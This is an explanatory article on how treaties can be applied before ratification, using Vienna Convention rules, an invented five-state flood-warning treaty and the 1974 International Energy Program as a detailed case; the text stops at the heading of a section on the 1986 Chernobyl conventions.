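# Provisional application and other ratification shortcuts in international regimes created in haste

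## How a treaty takes effect, and the ways to shorten the wait

Provisional application means carrying out a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force. States use it because a treaty normally obliges them to perform only after they have ratified it, and ratification is slow. Governments that conclude an agreement during an emergency may not be able to wait for their parliaments. Besides provisional application, they can consent by signature alone, set a very low bar for entry into force, act through an organisation that already has power over its members, or exchange promises that are not a treaty. Governments have faced this problem over oil supply, nuclear accidents, trade and chemical weapons, and would face it again over any agreement on advanced AI that they wanted working within weeks.

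Most of the rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The Convention itself took more than ten years to enter into force. A conference in Vienna adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day, but it did not take effect until 27 January 1980.

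### From an agreed text to a binding treaty

The first step is adoption, which the United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines as the formal act that settles the form and content of the proposed text. Adoption obliges no state to perform the treaty, but a few procedural clauses apply from that moment because every later step depends on them. These clauses set out how states may consent, when the treaty enters into force, and what the depositary does. The depositary is the government or organisation that keeps the treaty and records signatures and consents. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 multilateral treaties, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012).

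The depositary then opens the treaty for signature. In most multilateral treaties, signature is subject to ratification, so a state that signs approves the text and signals that it intends to join, but doesn't yet take on the treaty's duties. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without further authorization, but anyone else needs a document called full powers, which one of those three must issue.

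People often confuse the two meanings of ratification. In domestic law, it is whatever approval the constitution requires, usually a vote in parliament. In international law, it is the act by which a state consents to be bound, done by depositing a signed instrument with the depositary. A parliament can therefore approve a treaty without the state having any duties under it, because the government has not yet deposited the instrument. In certain cases, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) explains, governments deposit an instrument of "acceptance" or "approval" instead, because their constitution does not require the head of state to ratify. The legal effect is the same. A state that never signed can usually accede, which combines signature and ratification in one step.

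Even after consenting, a state may have nothing to perform, because the treaty may not yet be in force. The Vienna Convention calls a state that has consented a "contracting state", and calls it a "party" only once the treaty is also in force for it. That happens when the treaty reaches its entry-into-force threshold, which is the number or kind of consents it requires. If the negotiators set no threshold, all the negotiating states must consent by default.

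Treaties differ widely in how many states must consent before they take effect. The 1967 Protocol relating to the Status of Refugees needed six accessions and entered into force on the day of the sixth. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty consents, followed by a wait of at least sixty days. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state on a list annexed to it, followed by a wait of 180 days. In 2024, 28 years after that treaty opened for signature, the *Signature and Ratification Guide* that its own organisation, the CTBTO, wrote for governments still described ratification as consent to become bound whenever the treaty enters into force.

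Signature and ratification are separate steps so that a government has time to win approval at home and pass implementing legislation, the domestic law it needs to carry out the treaty, before other states can hold it responsible. A government that took on the duty before going to parliament would risk breaching the treaty from the first day.

Much of the delay therefore arises at home, and treaties generally set no deadline for signatories to ratify. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 was an exception. It opened for signature on 1 May 1999 and required instruments by 30 June, though a committee could extend the time. States that ratify early must also wait for enough others to reach the threshold. The fixed waiting period comes last and is usually the shortest part of the delay, as well as the only predictable part.

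### What a signature alone requires

Even before a treaty takes effect, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state that has signed subject to ratification to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, as the United States and Israel both did in notifications about the statute of the International Criminal Court. A state that has consented to be bound has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, as long as the wait is not unduly long.

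This obligation forbids a signatory to wreck the treaty but does not require it to carry out the treaty's terms. If a convention obliges states to report industrial accidents, for example, a signatory that fails to report one has probably not violated Article 18, because the convention can still work once it is in force. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* states that signing subject to ratification creates no positive legal obligations under the treaty. This is a serious gap for a regime created in haste, because the positive obligations (to report, inspect and share) are normally the reason for the haste.

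### Provisional application under Article 25

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states apply a treaty or part of it provisionally before it enters into force if the treaty so provides or if the negotiating states "have in some other manner so agreed". Unless they have agreed otherwise, provisional application ends for any state that notifies the others that it does not intend to become a party.

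The article leaves much open, including what kind of agreement suffices and what happens to a state that breaks the provisional rules. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that works on codifying international law, took up these questions in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), which consists of twelve guidelines with commentaries and an annex of sample clauses. The guidelines' final wording is in the UN General Assembly's *Provisional application of treaties* (2021), the resolution by which the Assembly took note of the Guide and brought it to governments' attention. The Guide is not itself binding. The Commission presents it as mostly a description of existing law, with some passages closer to recommendation.

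Guideline 3 restates the general rule and widens it slightly. States that took no part in the negotiations can also apply a treaty provisionally if they consent. A state whose own ratification is pending can continue to apply a treaty provisionally after the treaty has entered into force for others. States can also apply only part of a treaty provisionally. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, for example, allows a state to declare when it ratifies that it will apply the core prohibition, in the first paragraph of Article 1, before the convention enters into force.

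Guideline 4 deals with the form of the agreement. The simplest form is a clause in the treaty itself. Failing that, states can conclude a separate treaty, as members of the Council of Europe did at Madrid in 2009 to apply parts of a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights while its ratification was delayed. The Commission also accepts "any other means or arrangements" and gives two examples. One is a resolution or decision of an international organisation or conference, if it reflects the agreement of the states concerned. The other is a declaration by one state, which the Commission wants the others to accept expressly, not just by failing to object.

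It is doubtful how far negotiators can rely on the last two forms. *Provisional Application of Treaties and Other Topics* (2021), an account of the Commission's session published for the American Society of International Law, criticises the guideline as somewhat unbalanced. It reports that virtually all known agreements on provisional application are in the treaty itself or in a side agreement, and that there are very few examples, if any, of the more exotic forms. Negotiators who want early application would do well to write the clause into the treaty.

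Drafters also have to decide whether a state that does nothing will apply the treaty provisionally. The mine-ban clause requires states to opt in. The 1994 agreement on deep-seabed mining, which modified part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, used an opt-out instead. States that had consented to its adoption in the General Assembly were to apply it provisionally from 16 November 1994 unless they notified the depositary that they would not, or that they would do so only after a later signature or notification. An opt-out brings in many more states at the start, including some whose governments have barely considered the question.

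Under guideline 5, provisional application begins on the date and conditions the states have agreed. It may begin on signature, on a fixed day, on notification, or on a decision by an organisation. This can happen very quickly. The European Union and the United Kingdom signed their trade and cooperation agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021 until the end of April. The technique is not rare. Most treaties that states have applied provisionally are bilateral, but the Commission also points to a collection of 59 treaties concluded within the Economic Community of West African States between 1975 and 2010, 48 of which provided for provisional application.

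Under the Commission's guideline 6, provisional application produces a legally binding obligation to apply the treaty, or the relevant part of it, and states must perform that obligation in good faith. They can agree on something weaker, but they have to do so affirmatively, because the obligation is binding if the agreement is silent. An older United Nations handbook on final clauses describes provisional application as an option for a state that wishes to give effect to a treaty "without incurring the legal commitments under it". That description is hard to reconcile with guideline 6, and a government would be unwise to rely on it today.

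Under guideline 8, a state that breaches a provisionally applied obligation commits an internationally wrongful act and incurs international responsibility, under the same general rules as for any other breach. Guidelines 10 to 12 cover how a state's own constitution can limit what it takes on provisionally, which needs separate treatment.

### How it differs from entry into force

Because provisional application is binding, it can be mistaken for entry into force, and the Commission wanted to prevent that. Its 2018 draft of guideline 6 described the obligation as one to apply the treaty "as if the treaty were in force". In 2021 the Commission deleted those words because it thought them unnecessary and likely to confuse the two. In its commentary it adds that provisional application is not meant to create all the rights and obligations that follow from consent to be bound, and that not all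 the rules of treaty law govern it.

It is unsettled which of the Vienna Convention's rules carry over to provisional application. According to *Provisional Application of Treaties and Other Topics*, some members of the Commission thought that many or most of them did, while others regarded provisional application as a special case to which only a few applied. This disagreement is visible in guideline 7, which covers reservations, the statements by which a state excludes or modifies particular provisions for itself. The 2018 draft extended the Vienna rules on reservations to provisional application. Governments and other critics replied that no discernible practice supported this, and the final guideline leaves the question open.

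The largest practical difference between provisional application and entry into force is how a state can leave. A party to a treaty in force can withdraw only as the treaty or the general law of treaties permits, which commonly requires a formal denunciation and a period of notice. A state applying the treaty provisionally need only notify the others that it will not become a party. Guideline 9 goes further than Article 25 because the Commission recognised that a state may have other grounds for stopping. It may still intend to ratify but want to stop applying the treaty for now, or it may want to stop only towards a state that has committed a serious breach and continue with the rest. *Provisional Application of Treaties and Other Topics* reads the guideline as confirming what governments probably already understood, that a state may stop for any reason, on notice, unless the agreement provides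 otherwise.

The notice can take effect at once. The Commission considered adopting the notice period that the Vienna Convention sets for withdrawal from treaties with no exit clause, but decided against it, partly to preserve flexibility and partly because relevant practice was lacking. It did observe that some treaties, such as those that create institutions, warrant adequate warning. Negotiators can write a delay into the treaty. Under one bilateral agreement in the Commission's annex, the notice takes effect on the first day of the month after notification. Very few treaties include such a delay, at least among bilateral ones.

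Under the last paragraph of guideline 9, rights, obligations and legal situations that arose during provisional application survive its end, unless the states have agreed otherwise. A state that broke the rules in March and withdrew in April is still responsible for the breach. Provisional application usually ends, however, because the treaty enters into force between the states concerned.

Easy exit probably explains much of the appeal of provisional application. A government can start applying a treaty at once and truthfully tell its parliament that a vote against the treaty will end that application. Easy exit is a weakness for the other participants, who may plan inspections, stockpiles or budgets around a partner that can leave in a day.

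The International Law Commission cautioned in the general commentary that provisional application is neither a substitute for securing entry into force "nor a means of bypassing domestic procedures". It is voluntary, and the Guide creates no presumption in favour of using it. However, the Commission also mentions commodity agreements that never entered into force, yet whose members extended their provisional application beyond the date on which the agreements were due to end.

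### The other shortcuts

A definitive signature is itself consent to be bound, so the state does not need to ratify. The state is then in the same position as one that has ratified, and cannot easily withdraw. It still has to wait until enough other states have consented for the treaty to take effect. Definitive signature is common in bilateral treaties and rare in multilateral ones. The Tampere Convention of 1998, on telecommunications for disaster relief, offers it alongside ratification and accession. A government can use it only if its constitution allows the executive to commit the state alone, or if parliament has approved the text beforehand. As depositary, the UN Secretary-General presumes that a signature is subject to ratification unless something in writing confirms that it is definitive.

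Lowering the number of ratifications required for entry into force lets a treaty take effect sooner without changing domestic procedure. Each state still ratifies in its own time, but the treaty starts to operate once the first few have done so. It then binds only those states, which may not be the ones that matter most. Under the general rule, however, it remains in force even if the number of parties later falls below the threshold.

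A treaty can also set two thresholds, one for definitive entry into force and a lower one for provisional entry. Under the International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006, definitive entry into force required 12 producer governments with 60 per cent of the votes and 10 consumer governments with 60 per cent of imports. If these conditions were not met by 1 February 2008, the agreement could enter into force provisionally with 10 producer governments holding 50 per cent of the votes and 7 consumer governments accounting for 50 per cent of imports. Governments that had only given notice that they intended to apply the agreement provisionally counted toward the lower threshold. States that have brought a treaty into force this way owe one another its obligations.

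Another shortcut is a binding decision by an existing organisation, which needs no new treaty. Its members consented in advance, when they ratified a founding treaty that lets one of the organisation's organs bind them. Members of the United Nations, for instance, agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so a decision can bind them on the day the Council takes it. An organ can decide only what the founding treaty empowers it to decide. Such a decision differs from the resolutions the Commission had in mind in guideline 4, which only record an agreement to apply another treaty provisionally and create no duty for a state that did not agree.

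A political commitment is the fastest option because it creates no duty in international law. Governments can announce it and act on it the same day, usually without parliament. If one of them breaks it, the others can protest or retaliate by lawful means, but they have no legal claim. Article 18 does not apply either, because there is no treaty whose purpose anyone could defeat. A document's title does not settle whether it is a treaty. The International Law Commission notes that exchanges of notes, memorandums of understanding and even declarations of intent can be treaties if states conclude them as agreements under the law of treaties. Governments that want a political commitment should say so in the text.

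### A flood-warning treaty among five states

An invented case shows how these positions combine. Ardia, Belmar, Corvia, Dalmar and Elsia share a river. After a dam bursts, they negotiate a treaty that requires each to warn the others of any danger upstream. The treaty enters into force thirty days after the third state consents to it. States may consent by definitive signature, ratification or accession. Any signatory may declare that it will apply the treaty provisionally towards other states that do the same and, once the treaty is in force, towards its parties. A party may withdraw on one year's notice.

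| Date | What happens | Who must give warnings, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2030 | The five adopt the text | Nobody |
| 1 February 2030 | Ardia signs definitively. Belmar, Corvia and Dalmar sign subject to ratification. Belmar and Corvia also declare provisional application | Belmar and Corvia, to each other |
| 1 June 2030 | Belmar ratifies (second consent) | No change |
| 1 September 2030 | Dalmar ratifies (third consent) | No change; the thirty days begin |
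| 1 October 2030 | The treaty enters into force | Ardia, Belmar and Dalmar, to one another as parties. Corvia provisionally, to all three, and they to Corvia |
| 15 January 2031 | Corvia notifies the others that it will not become a party | Ardia, Belmar and Dalmar, to one another |
| 1 March 2031 | Elsia accedes | No change until 31 March, when Elsia becomes the fourth party |

In February 2030, Ardia has made the strongest commitment of the five states, but it has no duty to warn anyone, because the treaty it consented to is not in force and it did not declare provisional application. Belmar and Corvia are already carrying out their obligations under the treaty, although their parliaments have not approved it.

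Suppose that in April 2030 Corvia conceals a crack in one of its dams. It has committed a wrongful act against Belmar only. If Dalmar conceals a crack in the same week, it has broken no duty to warn, because it has only signed the treaty. But Dalmar might violate Article 18 if it tore out the river gauges on which the whole warning system depends. Elsia has not signed, so it could do either without breaching this treaty.

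In January 2031 Corvia's parliament votes the treaty down. The government sends its notice, and provisional application ends for Corvia that day. Its duty under Article 18 also ends, because the notice makes clear that Corvia will not join. Belmar's claim over the concealed crack survives. If Ardia's government also came to regret signing, it would have to give a year's notice and keep issuing warnings until the year was up.

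With a threshold of two consents, the treaty would have entered into force on 1 July 2030, three months sooner, though only between Ardia and Belmar. If all five had signed definitively on 1 February, it would have entered into force among all of them on 3 March. Corvia's parliament could then have kept Corvia out only by voting against the treaty before Corvia signed.

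## The International Energy Program of 1974: applied from the day of signature

Sixteen industrial countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program in Paris on 18 November 1974 and began applying it the same day. The agreement obliged them to hold emergency reserves of oil, to be ready to cut consumption, and to share oil in a serious shortage. It also provided for the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run the scheme. The agreement did not enter into force until 19 January 1976, and more than six years passed before the last of the sixteen gave its definitive consent. In the meantime the members relied on two of the shortcuts described above, provisional application and a binding decision by an existing organisation, both of which they used on the same day.

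### Why the founders wanted binding duties

The Middle East war of October 1973 brought an Arab oil embargo and a steep rise in prices. The importing countries already had some plans through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris body to which most industrial democracies belonged. Its Council had recommended in 1971 that members stockpile oil, and in 1972 it adopted a scheme for sharing supplies among its European members in an emergency. Neither measure helped much because, according to Richard Scott's *The History of the International Energy Agency* (1994), European governments had not fully kept up their stocks and lacked the political will to activate the sharing scheme.

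Thirteen governments met in Washington in February 1974. Their communiqué, which appears in the IEA's *Principal Documents* (1995), the third volume of the agency's history, called for a system of allocating oil in emergencies. France rejected the paragraph containing that call and the one that set up a group to continue the work. The other twelve negotiated in Brussels from March to November, joined by Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey. All seventeen except Norway signed the resulting agreement, and Norway made a separate one with the agency a few months later.

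The negotiators wanted a treaty because sharing oil in a shortage means sharing a loss. A government that ships oil abroad while its own drivers queue for petrol needs to know that the others will do the same when their turn comes. Scott writes that the founders had watched voluntary arrangements fail under this pressure and expected oil producers to put pressure on individual members in any future crisis. But the 1972 scheme was formally a decision of the OECD Council, so weak legal form cannot have been the only problem. The scheme was also loosely drafted, and governments had to agree to activate it in the middle of a crisis. Under the 1974 agreement, by contrast, emergency measures follow once the agency's secretariat finds that supplies have fallen far enough, unless a special majority of members votes to stop them.

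The original English text of the sharing rule appears in the Dutch government's treaty series, in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma* (1975). Article 7 gives each country a "supply right", which is the consumption it is still allowed after emergency cuts, minus the amount it must draw from its own reserves. For example, a country that may consume 93 units a day and must draw 10 of them from reserves has a supply right of 83. If its production and imports total 90, it owes the other members 7, and if they total only 75, it can claim 8.

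Private companies owned or controlled much of this oil, and the agreement placed no duties on them. A government that owed 7 units therefore needed domestic legal power to make companies deliver them. Several governments would have to ask their parliaments for that power, and the founders did not want to wait for the parliaments to decide.

### Two legal bases in four days

The negotiators left Brussels with two drafts, the treaty and a decision for the OECD Council to adopt. The Council had to act first because the treaty referred throughout to an agency within the OECD, and nobody was sure that the OECD would accept it. Decisions required unanimity among the OECD's twenty-four members, although a member could abstain without blocking the rest. France, which hosted the OECD, was sceptical. If it had voted no, the sixteen would have had to rewrite the treaty and found a separate organisation.

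On 15 November the OECD Council adopted the *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency* (1974), with France, Finland and Greece abstaining. The decision took effect that day. It established the agency as an autonomous body within the OECD, named the sixteen as its participating countries, and let their Governing Board make decisions that bound them. It also directed the Board to "decide upon and carry out" an International Energy Program with the same aims as the treaty.

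On Monday 18 November the sixteen countries signed the treaty, and the Governing Board held its first meeting immediately afterwards. They signed only an English text, although Article 76 makes the English, French and German texts equally authentic. Translators had not yet produced the French and German texts, which the Board adopted the following February.

At its first meeting the Board adopted the entire programme again, this time as its own decision. It declared that the agency and the participating countries would carry out the programme in the treaty, and that the countries would fulfil its obligations and enjoy its rights. In the preamble the members stated their wish to create "legally binding rights and obligations" through this decision as well. This second legal basis needed no new ratification because the Board acted under powers that the OECD Council had conferred three days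 earlier, and all sixteen countries had joined the OECD years before.

Scott concedes that the founders could have adopted the programme with binding effect through the OECD alone. They preferred a treaty because parliaments would commit themselves to it, because it was more formal and visible, and because its legal force would not depend on the OECD. The Board's decision made the programme the agency's own and formally created the committees that the treaty described. It also left a way for a signatory that never ratified to take part, which turned out to matter for Japan.

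### Article 68, phrase by phrase

A single sentence, Article 68.1, put the treaty into provisional application. Its exact wording matters because later negotiators have used similar language and argued over it.

The sentence opens with "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 67", which temporarily sets aside the ordinary procedure for entry into force. Belgium is the depositary under that procedure.

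The next words are "this Agreement shall be applied provisionally". The negotiators chose to apply the whole agreement, including the budget, the voting rules and the duty to share oil, rather than only the urgent chapters. The word "shall" makes provisional application a duty. Article 1 defines "Participating Countries" as the states for which the treaty is in force and those that apply it provisionally. Almost every obligation in the text falls on Participating Countries, so a state that had only signed had the same duties and votes as one that had ratified. The definition is unchanged in the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), the text as amended to February of that year.

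Because the agreement was to be applied provisionally "by all Signatory States", a government could not opt out when it signed or wait and opt in later. It could avoid provisional application only by not signing.

Under the limitation clause, which confines provisional application to what a state's own law allows, states were to apply the agreement "to the extent possible not inconsistent with their legislation". The grammar is clumsy, but the general sense is that a government had to do everything its law permitted, and a conflict over one duty did not release it from the rest. If a statute prevented it from ordering companies to export oil, it still had to pay its contribution and send data to the agency.

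It is harder to decide what counts as inconsistent with legislation. An act that a statute forbids plainly does, but a government is more likely to find that no statute authorises the act, and a mere lack of power is less obviously an inconsistency. Scott reads the clause generously, describing the duty as one to carry out the programme so far as existing legislation made that possible, and treating "the absence of legislative authority" as something a member could have pleaded. The negotiators probably meant this, because lack of power was the problem they expected, though a stricter reader could still hold a government to the literal words.

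The clause was hard to reconcile with the reasons for having a treaty. The founders had insisted on binding duties because no country would share oil without assurance that the others would too. Yet during provisional application, each country was bound only as far as its own laws allowed. A government with few emergency powers therefore owed much less than one with wide powers, which was fully bound, and the other members had agreed in advance to accept this.

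Article 66 reduced the problem over time. It obliged every Participating Country, even provisional members, to take the measures needed to implement the agreement, "including any necessary legislative measures". A government therefore had to ask its parliament for any legislation required, though it could not compel a vote. Once a state had consented to be bound and the agreement was in force for it, the state could no longer plead its own law as a reason for failing to perform.

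New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* illustrates the powers involved. New Zealand was not one of the sixteen, but it joined provisionally on 21 March 1975 on the same terms. Its parliament passed the Act on 14 December 1976 to enable the country "to carry out its obligations" under the agreement. The Act lets the government proclaim a petroleum emergency, regulate the supply and use of petroleum, and direct companies to supply particular customers. Outside an emergency, the minister can order larger companies to build up stocks and can demand information from them. Regulations under the Act prevail over other statutes and can protect a company that breaks a contract in order to comply. New Zealand deposited its consent fifteen days after the Act passed. Before the Act, it had applied the oil-sharing treaty for almost twenty-one months without these powers, and the limitation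 clause covered any obligations it lacked the power to meet.

Article 68.1 provides for provisional application "as from 18th November, 1974 following the first meeting of the Governing Board". On a strict reading, the Board met shortly before the treaty applied to anyone. It could do so lawfully because the OECD decision had created it the previous Friday. On that reading, the Board had also already adopted the programme under OECD rules when provisional application began.

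Scott's account of the two decisions does not discuss whether a member could still rely on its own legislation to limit its obligations if the programme was also binding through the OECD. If it could not, the limitation clause was worthless from the first day. No tribunal had to decide the point, but the better view is that a member could, because the Board adopted the programme as set out in the agreement, to be carried out "in accordance with its terms", and the limitation clause was one of those terms.

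### A deadline that most signatories missed

The treaty gave signatories until 1 May 1975, a little over five months, to notify Belgium of their consent. Only two of the sixteen met the deadline. The membership appendix in Scott's history gives the date of each consent, and the running total below adds up each state's votes under the original Article 62.

| Consent deposited | State | Votes | Running total | In force for that state |
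|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 1975 | Luxembourg | 3 | 3 | 19 January 1976 |
| 30 April 1975 | Japan | 18 | 21 | 19 January 1976 |
| 19 June 1975 | Denmark | 4 | 25 | 19 January 1976 |
| 28 July 1975 | Ireland | 3 | 28 | 19 January 1976 |
| 20 October 1975 | Germany | 11 | 39 | 19 January 1976 |
| 30 October 1975 | United Kingdom | 9 | 48 | 19 January 1976 |
| 17 November 1975 | Spain | 5 | 53 | 19 January 1976 |
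| 8 December 1975 | Switzerland | 4 | 57 | 19 January 1976 |
| 17 December 1975 | Canada | 8 | 65 | 19 January 1976 |
| 18 December 1975 | Sweden | 5 | 70 | 19 January 1976 |
| 9 January 1976 | United States | 51 | 121 | 19 January 1976 |
| 30 March 1976 | Netherlands | 5 | 126 | 9 April 1976 |
| 30 June 1976 | Austria | 4 | 130 | 10 July 1976 |
| 29 July 1976 | Belgium | 5 | 135 | 8 August 1976 |
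| 3 February 1978 | Italy | 9 | 144 | 13 February 1978 |
| 24 April 1981 | Turkey | 4 | 148 | 4 May 1981 |

The deadline mattered because its expiry could end provisional application. Under Article 68.2, provisional application would end for a state when the treaty entered into force for that state, sixty days after the state notified Belgium that it would not consent, or when the time limit for consent expired.

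The sixty-day delay before exit, which negotiators rarely write into a treaty, would have given the other members time to rearrange their supply plans. Leaving this way was still far easier than leaving once the treaty was in force. Article 69 then required twelve months' notice, which a party could not give until three years after provisional application began. A party could therefore give notice no earlier than November 1977, for departure a year later.

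Under Article 13 of the OECD decision, a country to which the treaty no longer applied, even provisionally, counted as having withdrawn from the agency. If the time limit had been allowed to expire, all but two of the founders would have lost their membership on 1 May 1975.

Article 67.4 allowed the Governing Board to extend the time limit, by majority vote, for any signatory that asked. The Board did so repeatedly, for roughly three to six months at a time, until each state had consented. Members usually had to explain why their procedures were taking so long, and the Board would agree to review the matter at an early meeting. At that pace, Turkey must have needed between about twelve and twenty-four extensions. Belgium also needed several, although it was the depositary and a Belgian diplomat, Etienne Davignon, chaired the Board.

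Short extensions usefully brought the question up for review several times a year, but they set no outer limit, and Turkey's provisional status lasted almost six and a half years. The Board also widened the procedure to cover newcomers. The original text allowed a state to join provisionally only until 1 May 1975. The members removed that date in May 1976, and Greece and Portugal later joined in the same way as New Zealand.

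After 19 January 1976, the agency's founding members fell into two groups, which voted in the Board on the same terms. Ten or eleven, depending on how one counts Japan, were full parties and could no longer cite conflicting domestic legislation as a reason not to apply the treaty. The treaty had not yet entered into force for the Netherlands, Austria, Belgium, Italy and Turkey, which continued to apply it provisionally and could still cite such legislation until they consented to be bound.

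### How far entry into force depended on the United States

Under Article 67.2, at least six states together holding at least 60 per cent of the combined voting weights in Article 62 had to consent before the treaty could enter into force. It would then take effect for those states on the tenth day after they had consented.

A state's combined voting weight was the sum of its general votes and its oil consumption votes. Each founder had three general votes, which made 48 in total. The treaty divided another 100 votes according to oil consumption. The United States had 48 of these, Japan 15 and Germany 8, while Ireland and Luxembourg had none. The United States therefore held 51 of the 148 combined votes, or about 34 per cent. Sixty per cent of 148 is 88.8, so the consenting states needed 89 votes.

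With the United States included, the threshold was easy to meet. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom could together supply the other 38 votes needed, and any two others would bring the number of states to six.

If the United States had not ratified, the other fifteen states would have held 97 votes, and the treaty could have taken effect only if those staying out held no more than eight of them. Canada alone could have stayed out, or two of the smallest states together, but the absence of any one of Japan, Germany, Italy or the United Kingdom would have kept the treaty from taking effect. The United States had no formal veto, but the treaty could take effect without it only if nearly all the other states consented.

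The United Kingdom's consent on 30 October 1975 satisfied the six-state condition. By 18 December ten states had consented, but they held only 70 votes. The American consent on 9 January 1976 raised that number to 121, and the treaty entered into force ten days later. If the United States had never consented and the other states had acted when they did, the consenting states would not have passed the required 89 votes until Italy joined them. The treaty would then have entered into force on 13 February 1978, more than two years later than it did. New Zealand's accession added three votes to the table, raising the table's total to 151 and the requirement to 91, but this changes neither date.

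The same weights governed most decisions in the Board. An ordinary majority required 60 per cent of the combined weights and half of the general votes cast. The United States could not block a decision alone, but it could with any one of Japan, Germany, Italy or the United Kingdom. The largest consumers could therefore together block an extension for a late signatory. Small states had more protection in an emergency. To stop the sharing measures after a finding of a general shortage, members needed 60 per cent of the combined weights and 36 general votes, which meant twelve of the sixteen countries. If the shortage affected a single country, stopping the measures took fourteen countries.

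### Japan

Scott's history gives two accounts of what Japan did. In one passage he lists Japan among the eleven states whose consents brought the treaty into force, and the appendix dates its consent to 30 April 1975. In another he explains that Japan considered itself sufficiently bound by the decisions of the OECD Council and the Board, and saw no need to ratify the treaty as well. Elsewhere he mentions that one founder, unnamed there, used the "alternative procedure" in the OECD decision.

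Article 13(b) sets out that procedure. A signatory to which the treaty had ceased to apply could remain in the agency by notifying the Governing Board and the government of Belgium in writing that the Board's adoption of the programme was binding on it. It would then have the same rights and obligations as a full party, unless the Board decided otherwise.

The discrepancy probably arose because Belgium also received ordinary consents. Japan's notice is dated one day before the deadline. If it was given under Article 13(b), the treaty would have ceased to apply provisionally to Japan when the time limit expired, and the OECD route would have taken over without a gap. The appendix has a single column for consents, and its compiler could easily have entered the notice there. Otherwise, Scott, who took part in the Brussels negotiations and then served in the agency's secretariat, was wrong about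 both Japan's choice and its reason for making it. That seems less likely, though only the wording of the notice could settle the matter.

So Japan was most likely bound through the OECD and never became a party to the treaty in the strict sense. The date of entry into force still holds, because the ten other states had 103 votes without Japan's 18, more than the 89 required. But American consent becomes more important, because the fourteen founders other than Japan and the United States held only 79 votes. On this reading, they could not have brought the treaty into force by themselves, even if all of them had ratified.

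The Board's decision provided a parallel legal basis that allowed Japan, a major oil importer, to take on the whole programme permanently without ratifying. Provisional application was meant only to cover the time until ratification.

### How the United States took part

The United States had pushed for the scheme from the start. At the Washington conference, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered to share part of the American oil supply in an emergency, a considerable offer from a country that produced much of its own oil. Thomas Enders signed the agreement for the United States in November, and it applied provisionally to the country from that day.

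The Ford administration treated the agreement as an executive agreement, which does not need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The President could commit the country abroad this way, but he still needed Congress to give him authority over oil companies at home. Antitrust law was also a difficulty, because the sharing system depended on oil companies pooling information about their supplies and agreeing who would deliver to whom, which is roughly what antitrust law exists to prevent.

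Congress supplied the missing powers in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which President Ford signed on 22 December 1975. The Act authorised the President to make rules requiring oil companies to take part in international allocation under the programme. It gave companies a defence against antitrust claims when they acted under approved arrangements, and it allowed the government to pass information to the agency. It also authorised a Strategic Petroleum Reserve and provided for contingency plans to conserve and ration fuel, which correspond to the treaty's remaining emergency duties. The government still had to buy the oil for the reserve.

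The United States deposited its consent eighteen days after the Act became law. Scott describes this sequence, with legislation first and consent second, as normal under Article 66, and New Zealand followed it a year later. The United States, the largest member, therefore applied the agreement provisionally for thirteen months before it had express statutory authority to carry out international allocation. In a crisis during those months, the limitation clause would have mattered more to the United States than to any other signatory, because so much of the group's oil was under American control.

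Even with the Act in place, companies did not begin sending the agency their sensitive supply data during the 1990 Gulf crisis until the US Secretary of Energy had issued written antitrust clearances in mid-August.

### Whether anyone used the legislation excuse

Scott maintains that the signatories were fully able to meet their obligations during provisional application, and that no member ever had occasion to blame a failure on missing legislation. If this is right, it is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply a treaty before it enters into force. But the claim comes from an official history by a former insider, so it needs some testing.

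The sharing system was almost certainly never triggered between November 1974 and January 1976. The IEA volume of principal documents lists the main decisions on oil security in order, and it contains no activation in those months and no vote to prevent one. The first supply disruption it covers began in 1979. The volume is a selection, so an omission proves little by itself. But sharing oil in an emergency was the agency's central purpose, and a first use of the system is very unlikely to have been left out of both the volume and a history detailed enough to devote pages to the languages of the agency's documents.

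The emergency system was also unfinished. Article 6 required the Board to settle the practical procedures for allocating oil "promptly". The Board adopted its Emergency Management Manual in May 1976, four months after entry into force. Article 2 had given it until 1 July 1975 to set a date for raising the reserve requirement from 60 days of imports to 90, but the decision to raise it dates from November 1976. The agency's accomplishments in its first months were mostly institutional. It set up a budget committee and a working party with the oil industry in November 1974, and in February 1975 it created an industry advisory board and adopted procedures for consulting oil companies.

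Members therefore performed the duties that were politically easiest. They attended meetings, voted, paid their contributions and built an organisation. No member had to take oil from its own companies and send it abroad, which was the duty for which members were most likely to lack legislation, so it is not surprising that none needed to use that lack as an excuse.

The reserve requirement is a harder case for Scott because it applied from the first day, whether or not there was a shortage. Austria and Turkey made declarations about oil stocks when they signed. The Board concluded that these were consistent with the agreement and did not treat them as reservations, but that does not establish that either country held 60 days of reserves. The surveys of members' emergency legislation that Scott cites date from 1989, so they cannot show what governments were able to do in 1975. His claim that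 no member invoked its legislation is plausible, but the only support for his broader claim that all of them met their obligations in full is his own statement.

Provisional application eventually overlapped with an oil crisis, during which two members could still plead their own legislation. Turkey was still a provisional member when supplies tightened in 1979, and it did not consent until April 1981. Portugal applied the agreement provisionally from May 1980 to July 1981. The Board and its ministers responded to the crisis with import ceilings, consultations on stocks and measures to correct imbalances between members. The list of documents again contains no activation of the sharing system.

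## The 1986 Chernobyl conventions: three consents and voluntary early application

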